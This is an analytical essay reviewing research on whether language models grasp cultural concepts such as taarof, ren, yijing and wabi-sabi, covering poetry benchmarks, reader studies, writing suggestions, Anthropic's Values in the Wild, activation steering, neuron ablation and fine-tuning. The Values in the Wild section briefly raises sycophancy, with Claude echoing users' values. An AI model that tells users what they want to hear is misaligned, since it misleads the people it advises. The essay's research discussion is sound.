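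Qwen's tonal score in Zhao and colleagues' study was only 57.0%, partly because they gave a tonal score of zero to every poem with a wrong line length. The tonal score therefore could not exceed the line-length score, so it doesn't support their conclusion that tones are harder than line lengths. In the poems with correct line lengths, about 92% of the characters had the right tone. That still leaves four or five wrong tones in a poem of 60 characters, which a strict reader would notice.

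Even a model's score for following the tonal rules depends on which standard of pronunciation the researchers use. Zhao and colleagues checked tones against a modern Mandarin standard, as did *PoeTone* (Qu, Yuan and Färber, 2025), another study of *ci*. Some characters have changed tone class since the Song dynasty, when the genre flourished, so a model that followed the old pronunciation could lose marks.

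Qu and colleagues also had models state the rules of a pattern before writing the poem. The models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them, even though the rules leave little room for interpretation. GPT-4o's score for form fell from 78.6% to 71.1%.

### New poems and old ones

A model that completes a famous Tang couplet correctly may have memorised it. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives models the same tasks with historical poems and with 1,406 poems in strict classical forms contributed by 30 living poets, mostly students and young scholars. About a fifth of the contributed poems are on modern themes, including one that laments a withdrawn job offer.

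One task was to choose the line that completes a parallel couplet, in which the words of one line must match those of the other in grammar and category. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly for 88.4% of Tang couplets and 72.1% of new ones, while experienced student poets chose correctly for 97.0% of the new ones. In another task, some wrong answers fitted the meaning but broke the tonal pattern. The student poets often rejected these, but Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 frequently chose them.

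The hardest task was to put the eight lines of a shuffled poem back in order. Without guidance, four models succeeded at most 3% of the time, while the student poets succeeded 36.6% of the time. When the models were prompted to find the rhymes first and then the parallel couplets, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose to 36%, and the student poets reached 48% in that version.

Most of Gemini's failures were errors of form. In a closer analysis of 100 poems, it produced an order with correct rhymes, tones and couplets 43 times, and 36 of these were entirely right. The student poets got the form right 74 times and the whole order right 48 times. Gemini may therefore be good at following the thought of a poem once the form is in place, or the 43 poems whose form it got right may have been easier than the rest.

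*GhazalBench* (2026) tests memory more directly, by measuring how well models complete and recognise couplets by Hafez and Saadi, two of the most famous Persian poets. A high score would show that a model knows the canon of Persian ghazals, as any good reader of them does, but not that it could write a good new one.

### What specialists make of the results

A poem's quality depends only partly on correct form. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, had two scholars of classical poetry rate 150 Tang-style poems, 50 from each of three small open models. Each poem was scored from 1 to 5 by one scholar. Qwen's poems averaged 4.53, Gemma's 3.76 and DeepSeek's 3.72. Gemma's poems scored 4.56 on theme but only 1.72 on prosody. They often broke the tonal rules and sometimes had English words in the middle of a Chinese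 line.

When the models judged one another's poems, they missed this and rated Gemma's poems almost as highly as Qwen's. Across all 150 poems, the models' marks for imagery barely correlated with the scholars' (0.10). This is a problem for other studies of *ci* that used models as judges. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent connection between form and literary quality, but they relied on models to mark quality. In *PoeTone*, GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 Turbo marked poems for yijing and also wrote some of the poems.

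Qwen's score of 4.53 is impressive, but the scholars rated no human-written poems in the same test, so we don't know how they would have scored a good human imitation or a poem by Du Fu himself. Only one scholar rated each poem, so we also can't tell how closely another scholar would have agreed.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the models connected images with their traditional emotions. The models linked wild geese with sadness but did not do the same for willows, which have stood for parting for centuries, partly because the Chinese word for willow sounds like the word for "stay". The researchers measured these links with software trained mainly on prose, which may partly explain the result. If the finding is right, the models had the vocabulary of Tang poetry but lacked one of its best-known associations.

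### What readers' preferences show

In the haiku study, 144 students at Japanese universities, most of them native speakers, rated the models' poems alongside prize-winning haiku by people. On average, the two groups of poems received similar ratings, mostly between 3 and 4 out of 5. The students could not tell GPT-5's haiku from human ones (49.3% correct), but did better with those by an older model, LLaMA-2 (67.0%). Oddi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that had already found that readers couldn't tell human haiku from a machine's.

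I think the ratings are better evidence that the students judged differently from contest judges than that models now write prize-winning haiku. The students rated the poems that judges had picked from the contest entries about the same as a set that included work by very small models. They may have been rewarding fluency, which nearly all the poems had. Haiku poets might have separated the poems more sharply. Adding some rejected contest entries to the test would show whether a group of raters can see what the judges saw.

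Readers with more training also have trouble telling who wrote a poem. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four people with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese literature judged 600 poems each and couldn't reliably identify the ones by models. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five students of Korean literature ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Human poems averaged 48.8 out of 80 points. GPT-5.2's poems averaged 26.2 without guidance on features of form and 45.0 with it. The guidance made the poems seem much more human, but the students didn't rank the poems by quality.

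Passing for human is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because readers' judgements of authorship are linked to what they like. The haiku students' ratings predicted fairly well whether they would call a poem human, but hardly better than chance whether they would be right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found the same in data from an experiment with English poems. For each extra point a reader gave a poem on a seven-point scale, the reader was 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, although the AI poems had higher ratings on average. Readers may assume that a person wrote the poems they enjoy, or they may enjoy a poem more because they suspect a person wrote it. In either case, being liked and passing for human are not independent successes.

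Still, readers' responses matter a great deal for some concepts. Yijing arises in the reader's mind, so if practised readers consistently found it in a model's new poems, it would be odd to insist that the poems lacked it. Their responses would show that the poems succeed, but not that the model has command of yijing, because a writer can produce a fine line by luck or by following a formula, and someone else may have picked it out.

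In these studies, someone other than the model usually selected the poems that people judged. Qu and colleagues chose each model's best poems for human readers by their scores for form and quality, and *Shaer* (2026), a study of Arabic poetry, also used top-ranked poems for its human evaluation. Poets discard most of what they write too, but they make the choice themselves, and what they discard shows much of their taste. Researchers could give a model twenty of its own drafts, all correct in form, and ask it to keep two. If experienced poets in the tradition kept the same ones far more often than chance, and the model could improve the drafts it had rejected, this would be much better evidence that it commands the style than any number of readers liking poems selected for them.

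## What models do when no culture is requested

In the studies of verbal style, the prompt specified the form or local style. A model that complies may be like an actor who plays a devout man but never prays at home. The actor's behaviour at home is better evidence of his values, and the nearest equivalent for a model is its default behaviour, when no culture is requested.

A model's default behaviour is useful evidence only when a person from the culture would probably draw on the concept without a reminder. If a model fixes a spreadsheet without using taarof, we learn nothing, because the task gave no occasion for it.

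### Clues in a picture game

In the parlour game Dixit, every card has a surreal picture. One player, the storyteller, chooses a card and gives a clue to it. The others each add a card that might fit the clue, then vote for the one they think is the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of them find it, so a good clue hints at the picture without describing it. For a card with a cloaked woman in a wintry scene, one player said "Let it go", a song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the card.

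*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) compared clues like this one with clues by six models. The human clues came from 350 rounds played in English on a website between 2012 and 2021. Each model saw only the storyteller's card and wrote one clue under each of two prompts. The plain prompt gave the rules and asked for three to six words. The fuller prompt also told the model to think about how the other players would perceive the clue, and to base it on emotions, metaphors, allusions and other figurative language.

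Two Gemini models rated all the clues without knowing who had written them. They judged that 43% of the human clues required some cultural knowledge, such as a Bible story or a line from a film, compared with only 3.9% of the model-written clues. Clues from all six models scored close to the bottom of the scale under both prompts, and inviting the models to use allusions made no significant difference.

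The fuller prompt did change the clues in other ways. For the cloaked woman, GLM-4.6V-Flash wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak" under the plain prompt and "The lone wanderer in the vast, silent expanse" under the fuller one. The raters judged 93% of its plain-prompt clues too specific, but only 12% of its fuller-prompt clues, which were also more figurative than people's. The models could evidently produce metaphors on request, but only ones that any English speaker could follow. The improvement is relevant to yijing, which also depends on leaving something to the imagination, although here the models had to be told to do so.

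The comparison favours people because they chose their own cards, often with a clue already in mind, whereas the models had to write a clue for whatever card they received. For example, a player who has just thought of *Frozen* will choose the snowy card. The models also knew nothing about the other players, so some caution about references was reasonable. But the gap is probably too large for these differences to explain all of it. It also doesn't depend on the Gemini raters, since five of the researchers rated 150 of the clues, also without knowing who had written them, and found a similar gap.

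The models probably didn't lack the knowledge either, since text about *Frozen* is so common. More likely, they had learned the references but didn't use them, which would be an application gap. However, all six were open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in those that had it. Kommers and colleagues leave open whether larger models would do the same. The study also tests only whether models draw on shared culture, such as a Disney song, without being asked. Applying a virtue like ren or an aesthetic concept like wabi-sabi unasked would require more than that.

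### Suggestions to Indian and American writers

A model's defaults can also change what its users write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each group saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key. The prompt gave GPT-4o the topic but no country.

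GPT-4o's first food suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The researchers had earlier tried adding "Give American suggestions" to the prompt. With or without this instruction, the suggestions were Western until the text contained something Indian, and then they became Indian.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions also made essays from the same country more alike, so some of this increase had nothing to do with either country's style.

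The researchers therefore tested the direction of the change by comparing essays that one group wrote with suggestions to essays that the other group wrote without them. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, and because each essay appears in dozens of pairs, the thousands of similarity scores provide much less evidence than the same number of independent scores would.

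In a second test, a classifier guessed whether an Indian or an American had written a text. On the leave emails, which don't ask about food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount for Indian and American writers.

Indian participants also relied on the suggestions more. GPT-4o wrote about 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues regard this difference as part of the harm, not a flaw in the experiment. That is reasonable for studying what happens to Indian writers who use such a tool. But because of the difference, we can't tell how much of the change came from the American character of the suggestions and how much from the amount of text a single model wrote.

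I find the essays themselves more persuasive. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Another participant writing without suggestions described making chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with lemon pickle and date chutney. An essay written with suggestions described biryani's "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point, but the examples clearly show how a tool can offer insiders an outsider's thin description of their own culture.

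"Western" is only a rough name for this default, since the models in CAPRI mostly used metric units when they had no cue.

### Culture in ordinary tasks

Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culture is Everywhere* that benchmarks should count tasks like the leave email as cultural, though few would. They define a task as cultural if doing it well depends on cultural context, knowledge, norms or users' expectations, which covers much of what people ask assistants to do. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, so a test that rewards concise emails would favour a model that left the remark out. A reply of "Good question!" in informal Korean is grammatical but awkward, because it follows English habits of conversation.

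If they are right, a test made up of labelled cultural questions misses most cases, and the label spoils many of those it includes by revealing which knowledge the model should use, as "Iranian etiquette" does. A traveller who asks only for the Persian for "thank you" gives no such cue, and a benchmark would probably treat her request as a translation exercise.

The argument also suggests one way assistant training could produce a Western default. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If a developer collects ratings from all three countries without correcting for this difference, a reply that delights Americans will score higher than one that delights Japanese users just as much, and training will favour it.

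*Culture is Everywhere* is a position paper, so its examples show that ordinary tasks can go wrong in this way but not how often they do. Its definition is also so broad that researchers would need a way to decide what to test first. They could collect real requests, remove anything that labels them as cultural, and ask people from several countries to mark what is missing or out of place in the replies. I expect these people would find many problems in a letter of condolence and few in a corrected computer program.

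### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values that the company's assistant, Claude, expresses in real conversations rather than tests. The researchers started with 700,000 user conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies called for judgement and not just facts. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and labelled the values in each reply, counting any normative consideration that seemed to influence it. Reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback, and accepted the labels for Claude's values 98.8% of the time.

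The study found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Helpfulness and transparency were also among the values that varied least from task to task. We might expect a good consultant in almost any country to show the same values.

Culturally specific values are much harder to find. Huang and colleagues list filial piety, the respect and care that Confucian ethics requires towards parents, but as an example of the many rare values. Three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. The label also doesn't show whether Claude raised filial piety or took it from the user, who may, for example, have expressed it when asking for a speech for his father's seventieth birthday.

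The researchers discuss a similar problem with prayers. When Claude writes a prayer for a user, religious devotion guides the text, so it counts as a value under their definition. But they doubt that this shows Claude holds the value.

Claude also often expresses the same values as its users. When a user had expressed a value and Claude was supportive, Claude expressed the same value 20.1% of the time. When Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted, this fell to 1.2%. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the matching is a suitable response to the user or sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear. Conversations in which Claude appealed to filial piety and the user hadn't would help show whether Claude holds that value.

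The method probably undercounts culturally specific values. Each label is an English phrase of one to four words, so a reply that helped a traveller refuse a gift in Tehran might be labelled "politeness", and one guided by ren might be labelled "benevolence". The researchers acknowledge that English labels may underrepresent other cultures. To protect privacy, they also removed any label that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values could have been lost.

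More common labels can also reflect a particular culture. In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" was among the values Claude expressed disproportionately often. Suppose a woman asks for advice because her widowed mother wants to move in with her. Many people would think it sensible to start with boundaries, but a Confucian adviser might start with what she owes her mother. The researchers recorded each conversation's task and the values the user stated, but not the user's country, so we can't tell whether Claude gives the same advice in different countries.

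Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of the conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content, and it was then more likely to state its values openly. By the behavioural definition, acting on a value despite pressure from the user is better evidence that a model holds it than agreeing with the user, however often. But the values that Huang and colleagues highlight in these cases, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty", are general ones that many cultures would recognise.

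### Respecting a virtue and holding it

Many of the values in the study fit the aims of Claude's training, which are to be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims are the same for every user. A single character could clearly respect the virtues of many cultures, but whether it could hold any one of them is less obvious.

The appendix to *Values in the Wild* gives a good example of respect, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asked a chatbot to prove that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot set out the arguments on both sides, and when the user insisted, it repeated that scholars disagree and suggested consulting one. Its values were labelled with terms including "religious respect" and "neutrality". The chatbot treated Islamic law as important to the user, but the law didn't guide its answer as it would guide a devout Muslim deciding whether to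 trade. This neutrality may also contribute to the middling answers that models give to value questionnaires.

Taarof is local, so a model that practised it only in Iranian settings would be using it correctly. Iranians who move to Oslo also learn to accept food the first time it is offered. But if the same model switched just as easily to Korean speech levels and Japanese apologies, the simplest explanation would be that it values courtesy in general and knows a lot about different customs. A good diplomat does both, and we would say that she respects taarof. Her behaviour might differ from an Iranian's only when taarof was inconvenient and nobody would mind if she dropped it.

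A model trained to be honest might also avoid taarof when speaking for itself, because the ritual can involve saying something false, as when a hungry guest says he couldn't eat another bite. An Iranian could answer that the host isn't deceived, because both host and guest know the ritual. A character that accepted this answer could practise taarof and still be honest.

Unlike taarof, which is a local custom, ren calls for loving one's fellow men everywhere. A model that held ren would therefore be guided by it with Norwegian users too, and might remind a man in Oslo of what he owes his elderly father. Ren would suit a model with a single character better than taarof does, since the model wouldn't need to change from one user to the next. But the developer would be giving everyone a Confucian adviser, and users with other views could object that this is unfair, just as a Confucian could object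 to hearing about healthy boundaries.

A taste for wabi-sabi would cause less trouble. A model could suggest a repaired bowl to anyone furnishing a tea room, explain why, and help order porcelain if the user still preferred it. People with strong tastes often do this for their friends.

### Adapting to the user's culture

Developers could instead have a model adapt to each user. The main argument for this is that a model that doesn't adapt isn't neutral, because it gives every user the same default. Some users then have to add instructions that others don't need, such as which language to reply in. Oh and colleagues call this extra effort a "cultural prompt engineering tax". The Indian writers seem to have faced a similar burden. They accepted a larger share of GPT-4o's suggestions than the Americans did, but each accepted suggestion added less to their writing speed.

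The default may also reinforce itself. If people whose habits don't fit the default stop using a model, the developer learns mainly from those who stay. Agarwal and colleagues add that text written with Western suggestions can end up online and become training data for later models.

But adapting means guessing who the user is, and the guess may be a stereotype. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas as their favourite festival. A tool that offered Diwali to every Indian would have been wrong about these three, and they might have found it more irritating than a tool that offered Christmas to everyone.

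Adapting to a user can also confirm what she already thinks. If she mentions family honour and the model then argues from family honour, it restates her opinion more eloquently. An adviser from her culture might have disagreed with her, as Confucius did with the Governor of She.

A model can also imitate a user's style without following the user's norms. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean who had written to ChatGPT informally and felt a bit offended when it replied in the same way, having thought of it as an assistant. In Korean, a superior can speak informally to someone who is expected to answer politely. To follow that norm, ChatGPT would have had to reply politely instead of copying the user's informal style. This example comes from only one forum post.

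Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users for samples of their writing or a short profile. This should reduce stereotyping, because the model can use information about the person instead of guessing from their country. It does less to stop the model from confirming what users already believe, because a model that knows a user's opinions can repeat them more accurately. I think developers should treat manner and advice differently. How formally to address someone is largely up to that person, so the model should follow their preference. When the model gives advice, it should be less deferential. The woman whose mother wants to move in would be better served by hearing about both boundaries and obligations, whatever country she lives in.

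The user's culture is also often the wrong one to adapt to. If the traveller in Tehran comes from Oslo, a model that adapted perfectly to her culture would treat the driver's offer as friendly and help her accept it, but she needs to know what the offer means to the driver.

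## What steering and training change

Researchers can learn whether a concept seems to guide a model by observing its default behaviour, but this doesn't show what inside the model is responsible. To find that out, they can change the model and see how its behaviour changes.

Suppose researchers make a small change to a model, and in prompts that never mention taarof it starts to insist on paying taxi drivers and to hesitate before asking favours, but still accepts a traditional drink from an employee. A stored definition of taarof couldn't explain this. Something in the model must be guiding its behaviour across these situations, and the change either strengthened it or added it. If only the model's replies to taxi drivers changed, it might just have learned a new reply.

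### Steering towards a country's values

A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces internal states, which are lists of numbers. The probe of Hong Kong and mainland slogans took these states as input. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the states while the model runs. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the direction.

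Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that match the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn ten World Values Survey questions into dilemmas about families, workplaces and the law, then selected 600 dilemmas. In one, the model has to support or oppose a company's proposal to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The method had four steps.

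1. The researchers took 300 dilemmas and paired each situation with each of its two possible answers, such as a traditional one and a secular one.
2. They ran both texts through the model and recorded its internal states.
3. They subtracted the states for the traditional answer from those for the secular answer, then averaged the differences. The situation was the same in both texts, so what remained was roughly the contrast between secular and traditional.
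4. While the model answered the other 300 dilemmas, they added this direction to its states in four layers, using the formula h′ = h + αv. Here h is the original state, v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushed the model towards the traditional answers.

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, instead of letting it write a reply. This avoids refusals. When they asked survey questions directly, Llama refused to answer 10% of them if the prompt included a short description of a persona and 30% if it included a detailed one.

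One study tested three models with three or four billion parameters and tried to move each towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Without steering, Qwen was 3.59 units from India's position on the map. A detailed profile of an Indian person reduced this to 2.40, and adding steering reduced it to 0.63. Llama moved much less, from 2.45 to 1.86. Profile and steering together brought the model significantly closer in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country, while just telling the model where it lived did so in one.

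These results are less impressive than they look. The profile for India describes a person who considers God very important and abortion rarely justifiable, so it already includes answers to the survey questions that the dilemmas came from. The steering direction contains nothing about India. For each country, the researchers chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the country's real position on a separate set of dilemmas. Two countries at the same point on the map would therefore be steered almost identically, however different their customs were.

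One profile also seems to contain a mistake. It describes the typical Mexican as "not at all happy", the last of four options. The researchers chose the option nearest the national average, so at least half of Mexicans would have had to give this answer. The researchers may have read the scale backwards.

### One direction or two

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units per unit of intended movement with steering alone and by 0.53 to 0.74 with the profile added. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.47. Dang and Masud (2026) treated the coupling in the models as confirmation that they matched human data in the first version of the study, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*.

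However, if the axes have similar scales, we would expect less movement than this from a correlation of 0.47. Steering along either axis also moved the models along nearly the same path. Both directions may have captured one broad contrast, such as that between liberal and conservative answers. A method that can't separate religion from self-expression is unlikely to isolate something as specific as filial piety.

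The effect also depended on the setting. When the researchers applied a steering direction from one kind of dilemma to others, it had opposite effects on Qwen in workplace and legal dilemmas. If strengthening a person's respect for tradition made her more traditional at work but less so in court, we would doubt that it was a single value.

Choosing between two actions is closer to behavior than rating the importance of God, but the two may not measure the same thing. The researchers had 65 Vietnamese people answer both the survey questions and some of the dilemmas. The survey answers significantly predicted the choices for six of the ten questions. For one of these, trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so people who said they trusted others apparently chose the trusting option less often.

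Researchers could use the same method for taarof by pairing an offer with a ritual refusal and with a plain acceptance. The resulting direction might capture only refusal, so they would also have to test it on the case of the chief executive who is offered the traditional drink. A refusal direction would make the model decline both the ride and the drink. If the model declined the ride but accepted the drink, steering would have made it more responsive to the situation, which would be good evidence that it already had some command of taarof.

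Other methods target a model's associations or outputs. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, designed a steering mechanism to bring a model's word associations closer to those of a particular culture. This could help with poetry in which a reader has to connect willows with parting. Commercial services don't give researchers access to a model's internal states, so *Training Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* adjusts the probabilities of the model's answers instead. It builds a panel of personas for each country from survey data and uses their disagreements to make the adjustment. This can improve the match with a country, but we learn little from it about what the model represented internally.

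### Switching neurons off

Researchers can also remove part of a model's activity and see which abilities get worse. For example, they can switch off a neuron, which is one of the numbers in the model's internal states, by setting it to zero. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that six models use to answer questions about everyday life in 16 countries.

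Testing millions of neurons one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its value by the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes as that value changes. This approximates how far the probability would fall if the neuron were turned off. They then excluded neurons that scored highly for reasons unrelated to cultural knowledge. Some of these help a model handle multiple-choice questions on any subject. Others respond to a country's name even when no cultural knowledge is needed, as in a story about where Matthew did an internship.

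The remaining "culture-general" neurons made up less than 1% of the total. The researchers found these neurons using questions about food, sport and working life, then tested the models on education, family and holidays, and on other benchmarks. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the models.

| | Everyday knowledge | Etiquette | Survey values | General common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
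| Guessing | 25.0 | 33.3 | 49.9 | 20.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, intact | 64.2 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 79.7 |
| Gemma, culture neurons off | 37.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemma, random neurons off | 63.6 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, intact | 60.2 | 47.7 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| Llama, culture neurons off | 32.2 | 37.7 | 51.7 | 52.0 |

With its culture neurons switched off, Gemma lost most of its knowledge of topics that the researchers hadn't used to find those neurons, while its common sense declined much less. Its etiquette score also fell, which suggests that it uses some of the same neurons to judge manners and to recall what people eat. Llama's common sense declined sharply, so its losses may reflect more general damage. The link with values is weaker still, because the scores of two other models, phi-4 and Falcon 3, rose slightly when their culture neurons were off.

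Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to single countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, followed by answers about Spain. The pattern was less clear for etiquette, so the study gives little evidence of a separate group of neurons for Iranian manners, for example.

The neurons also did not act as a general signal that culture is relevant to a question. The most important culture-general neuron in Gemma helped with only 29% of the questions the researchers examined. The most important neuron for Iran helped with 38% of the Iranian questions and with some about Azerbaijan. This looks more like a store of particular facts than a disposition to behave as Iranians do.

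Two other studies found selective effects. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers 25 cultural groups, removing a culture's neurons mainly hurt performance on that culture. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off a culture's neurons mainly made a model worse at predicting text about that culture. But Yamamoto and colleagues couldn't reproduce the second study's results when they tried its method on Gemma, and switching off the neurons it identified hardly affected the answers to cultural questions. They suggest that those neurons respond to typical patterns of words. If so, the neurons might help a model predict the next line of a Persian novel without helping it answer questions about Iran.

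Even a clear result would show only that a model needs certain neurons for a task. To test whether those neurons guide the model's behaviour, researchers would have to switch them off and observe what it does, such as whether it still warns the traveller about her driver.

### Training a model on taarof

Training changes the model's parameters, so the effect lasts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model prompts with good replies and adjust its parameters to make those replies more probable. The model learns by predicting text, as in pretraining, but from a small set of chosen examples.

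In preference optimisation, developers train the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one while limiting how much the model changes.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3 8B. They used 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing, and kept all versions of the same original scenario in the same set. The training replies came from the five models in their main study and from GPT-4, which wrote appropriate and inappropriate replies that the researchers checked by hand. They also tested the model without this training, giving it 12 examples in its prompt, one for each topic in the benchmark.

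| Llama 3 8B | Taarof called for (78 scenarios) | Taarof out of place (27 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Untrained, 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The abstract reports improvements of 21.8% from fine-tuning and 42.3% from DPO. These are percentage points, and they apply only to scenarios that call for taarof. In relative terms, fine-tuning raised the score by 59% and DPO more than doubled it.

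Supervised fine-tuning beat putting 12 examples in the prompt by only about one scenario. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that Llama already had some knowledge of taarof, which the examples activated. This is plausible, but part of the gain may come from the model copying the examples.

DPO did much better, and the researchers describe its score as close to the 81.8% of native speakers. However, the native speakers answered a different set of scenarios, and they did far better where taarof was out of place (90.9%). GPT-4 also wrote some of the training examples and judged the replies, so DPO may partly have taught Llama to write replies that GPT-4 rates highly.

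### "Always refuse first"

The model may have learned only a rule of thumb. Many of the scenarios call for declining something, so a model that always refused first would score well without understanding taarof.

Results on the scenarios where taarof is out of place suggest that the model didn't simply start refusing everything after training. If it had, it should have done worse on them, but the number it got right rose from 17 to 21 with supervised fine-tuning and from 17 to 19 with DPO. These gains are too small to show that the model got better at telling when taarof is inappropriate.

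A rule with exceptions could still explain the results. For example, the model might have learned to refuse except when someone asks for feedback on a cake or hands out souvenirs at a ceremony. The researchers kept versions of the same scenario together when they split the data, but the training and test sets still covered the same topics. A test of transfer would leave a whole type of taarof out of training, for instance by training the model on food and gifts and testing it on who goes first through a door.

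The trained models' replies suggest that they learned more than just to refuse, though unevenly. In one scenario, a grandfather invites his grandchild to sit in the front of the car. Before training, Llama asked to sit in the back to enjoy the view. After supervised fine-tuning, it still asked for the back seat, but gave the right reason, which was to avoid taking the grandfather's place.

In another scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema. Playing one of the friends, the model trained with DPO insisted on paying and said, "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do." GPT-4 approved this reply, although the friends are not in anyone's home. The model had apparently learned a polite phrase and used it in the wrong setting.

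Most of the failures the researchers print involve forms of taarof other than refusing an offer. When an older relative asked where the family should go for New Year, the fine-tuned model immediately suggested fireworks, although a young guest should let others speak first. The model trained with DPO checked that a friend was comfortable lending it money for a house, but not when it borrowed a guitar. These examples may not be typical, but they show that the models hadn't learned to apply even this one courtesy reliably.

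Longer exchanges would be a good test, because the rule "always refuse first" doesn't cover later offers. Suppose a host offers tea three times, and in another version withdraws the offer after the first refusal because the kettle is broken. A model that has learned taarof should eventually accept in the first version and reassure the host in the second. Another test would move the scenarios to Oslo. If the trained model also refused coffee from a Norwegian colleague, it would have learned to be reluctant in general. Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't run either test, but they list longer exchanges and effects on other cultural norms as future work.

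### Training on written norms

Developers could instead give a model a culture's norms and have it reason from them. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) tried this for 18 countries. For each country, they gave a model the most common answers to 65 World Values Survey questions and asked it to turn the answers into norms. One American norm was that most people believe in life after death.

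They then used the norms in both prompting and training. For prompting, they gave the model the relevant norms. For training, they had the model write out its reasoning with the norms in the prompt, and kept the reasoning that led to the majority's answer. They trained the model on this reasoning with the norms removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to bring them up itself, and then used DPO on its correct and incorrect answers.

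Prompting and training both produced small gains. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the majority's answers, the largest model scored 65.55 without help, 68.24 with norms in the prompt, and 67.21 when shown some survey questions and answers. Training on the norms raised the score only to 66.73, or 66.90 with DPO.

The title's emphasis on reasoning is also questionable. Qwen2.5-14B, which has no special training in reasoning, rose from 66.56 to 68.86 with the same norms, and both scores were higher than the reasoning model's. The reasoning model gained slightly more (2.69 points against 2.30), but it had more room to improve.

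In one example, the original model was asked to say, as an American, whether it would object to drug addicts as neighbours. It reasoned from compassion and didn't object. After training, the model began its answer, "Growing up in the U.S., I've been influenced by cultural norms", and gave the majority's view. This is some progress, because the prompt didn't state the norm. But the prompt still told the model to answer as an American, so it was applying the norm on request. Few Americans would explain their feelings about a neighbour this way, and the reply sounds more like an observer describing Americans.

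Wang, Zhu and Sang also tested transfer to a questionnaire that covers Hofstede's six dimensions. The model trained with norms and DPO had the best average across four countries, 60.52. A model trained on reasoning without norms came within half a point of it, so the norms seem to have added little. The test also measured transfer only between questionnaires about values.

### Broader training and better instructions

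In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) cover more of culture than a value questionnaire does. Their dataset has 1,500 English examples across 30 areas of tangible and intangible culture, based on a UNESCO classification. They report that culturally fine-tuned models improved by 4–6% on a combined measure of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and had 18% fewer cultural failures.

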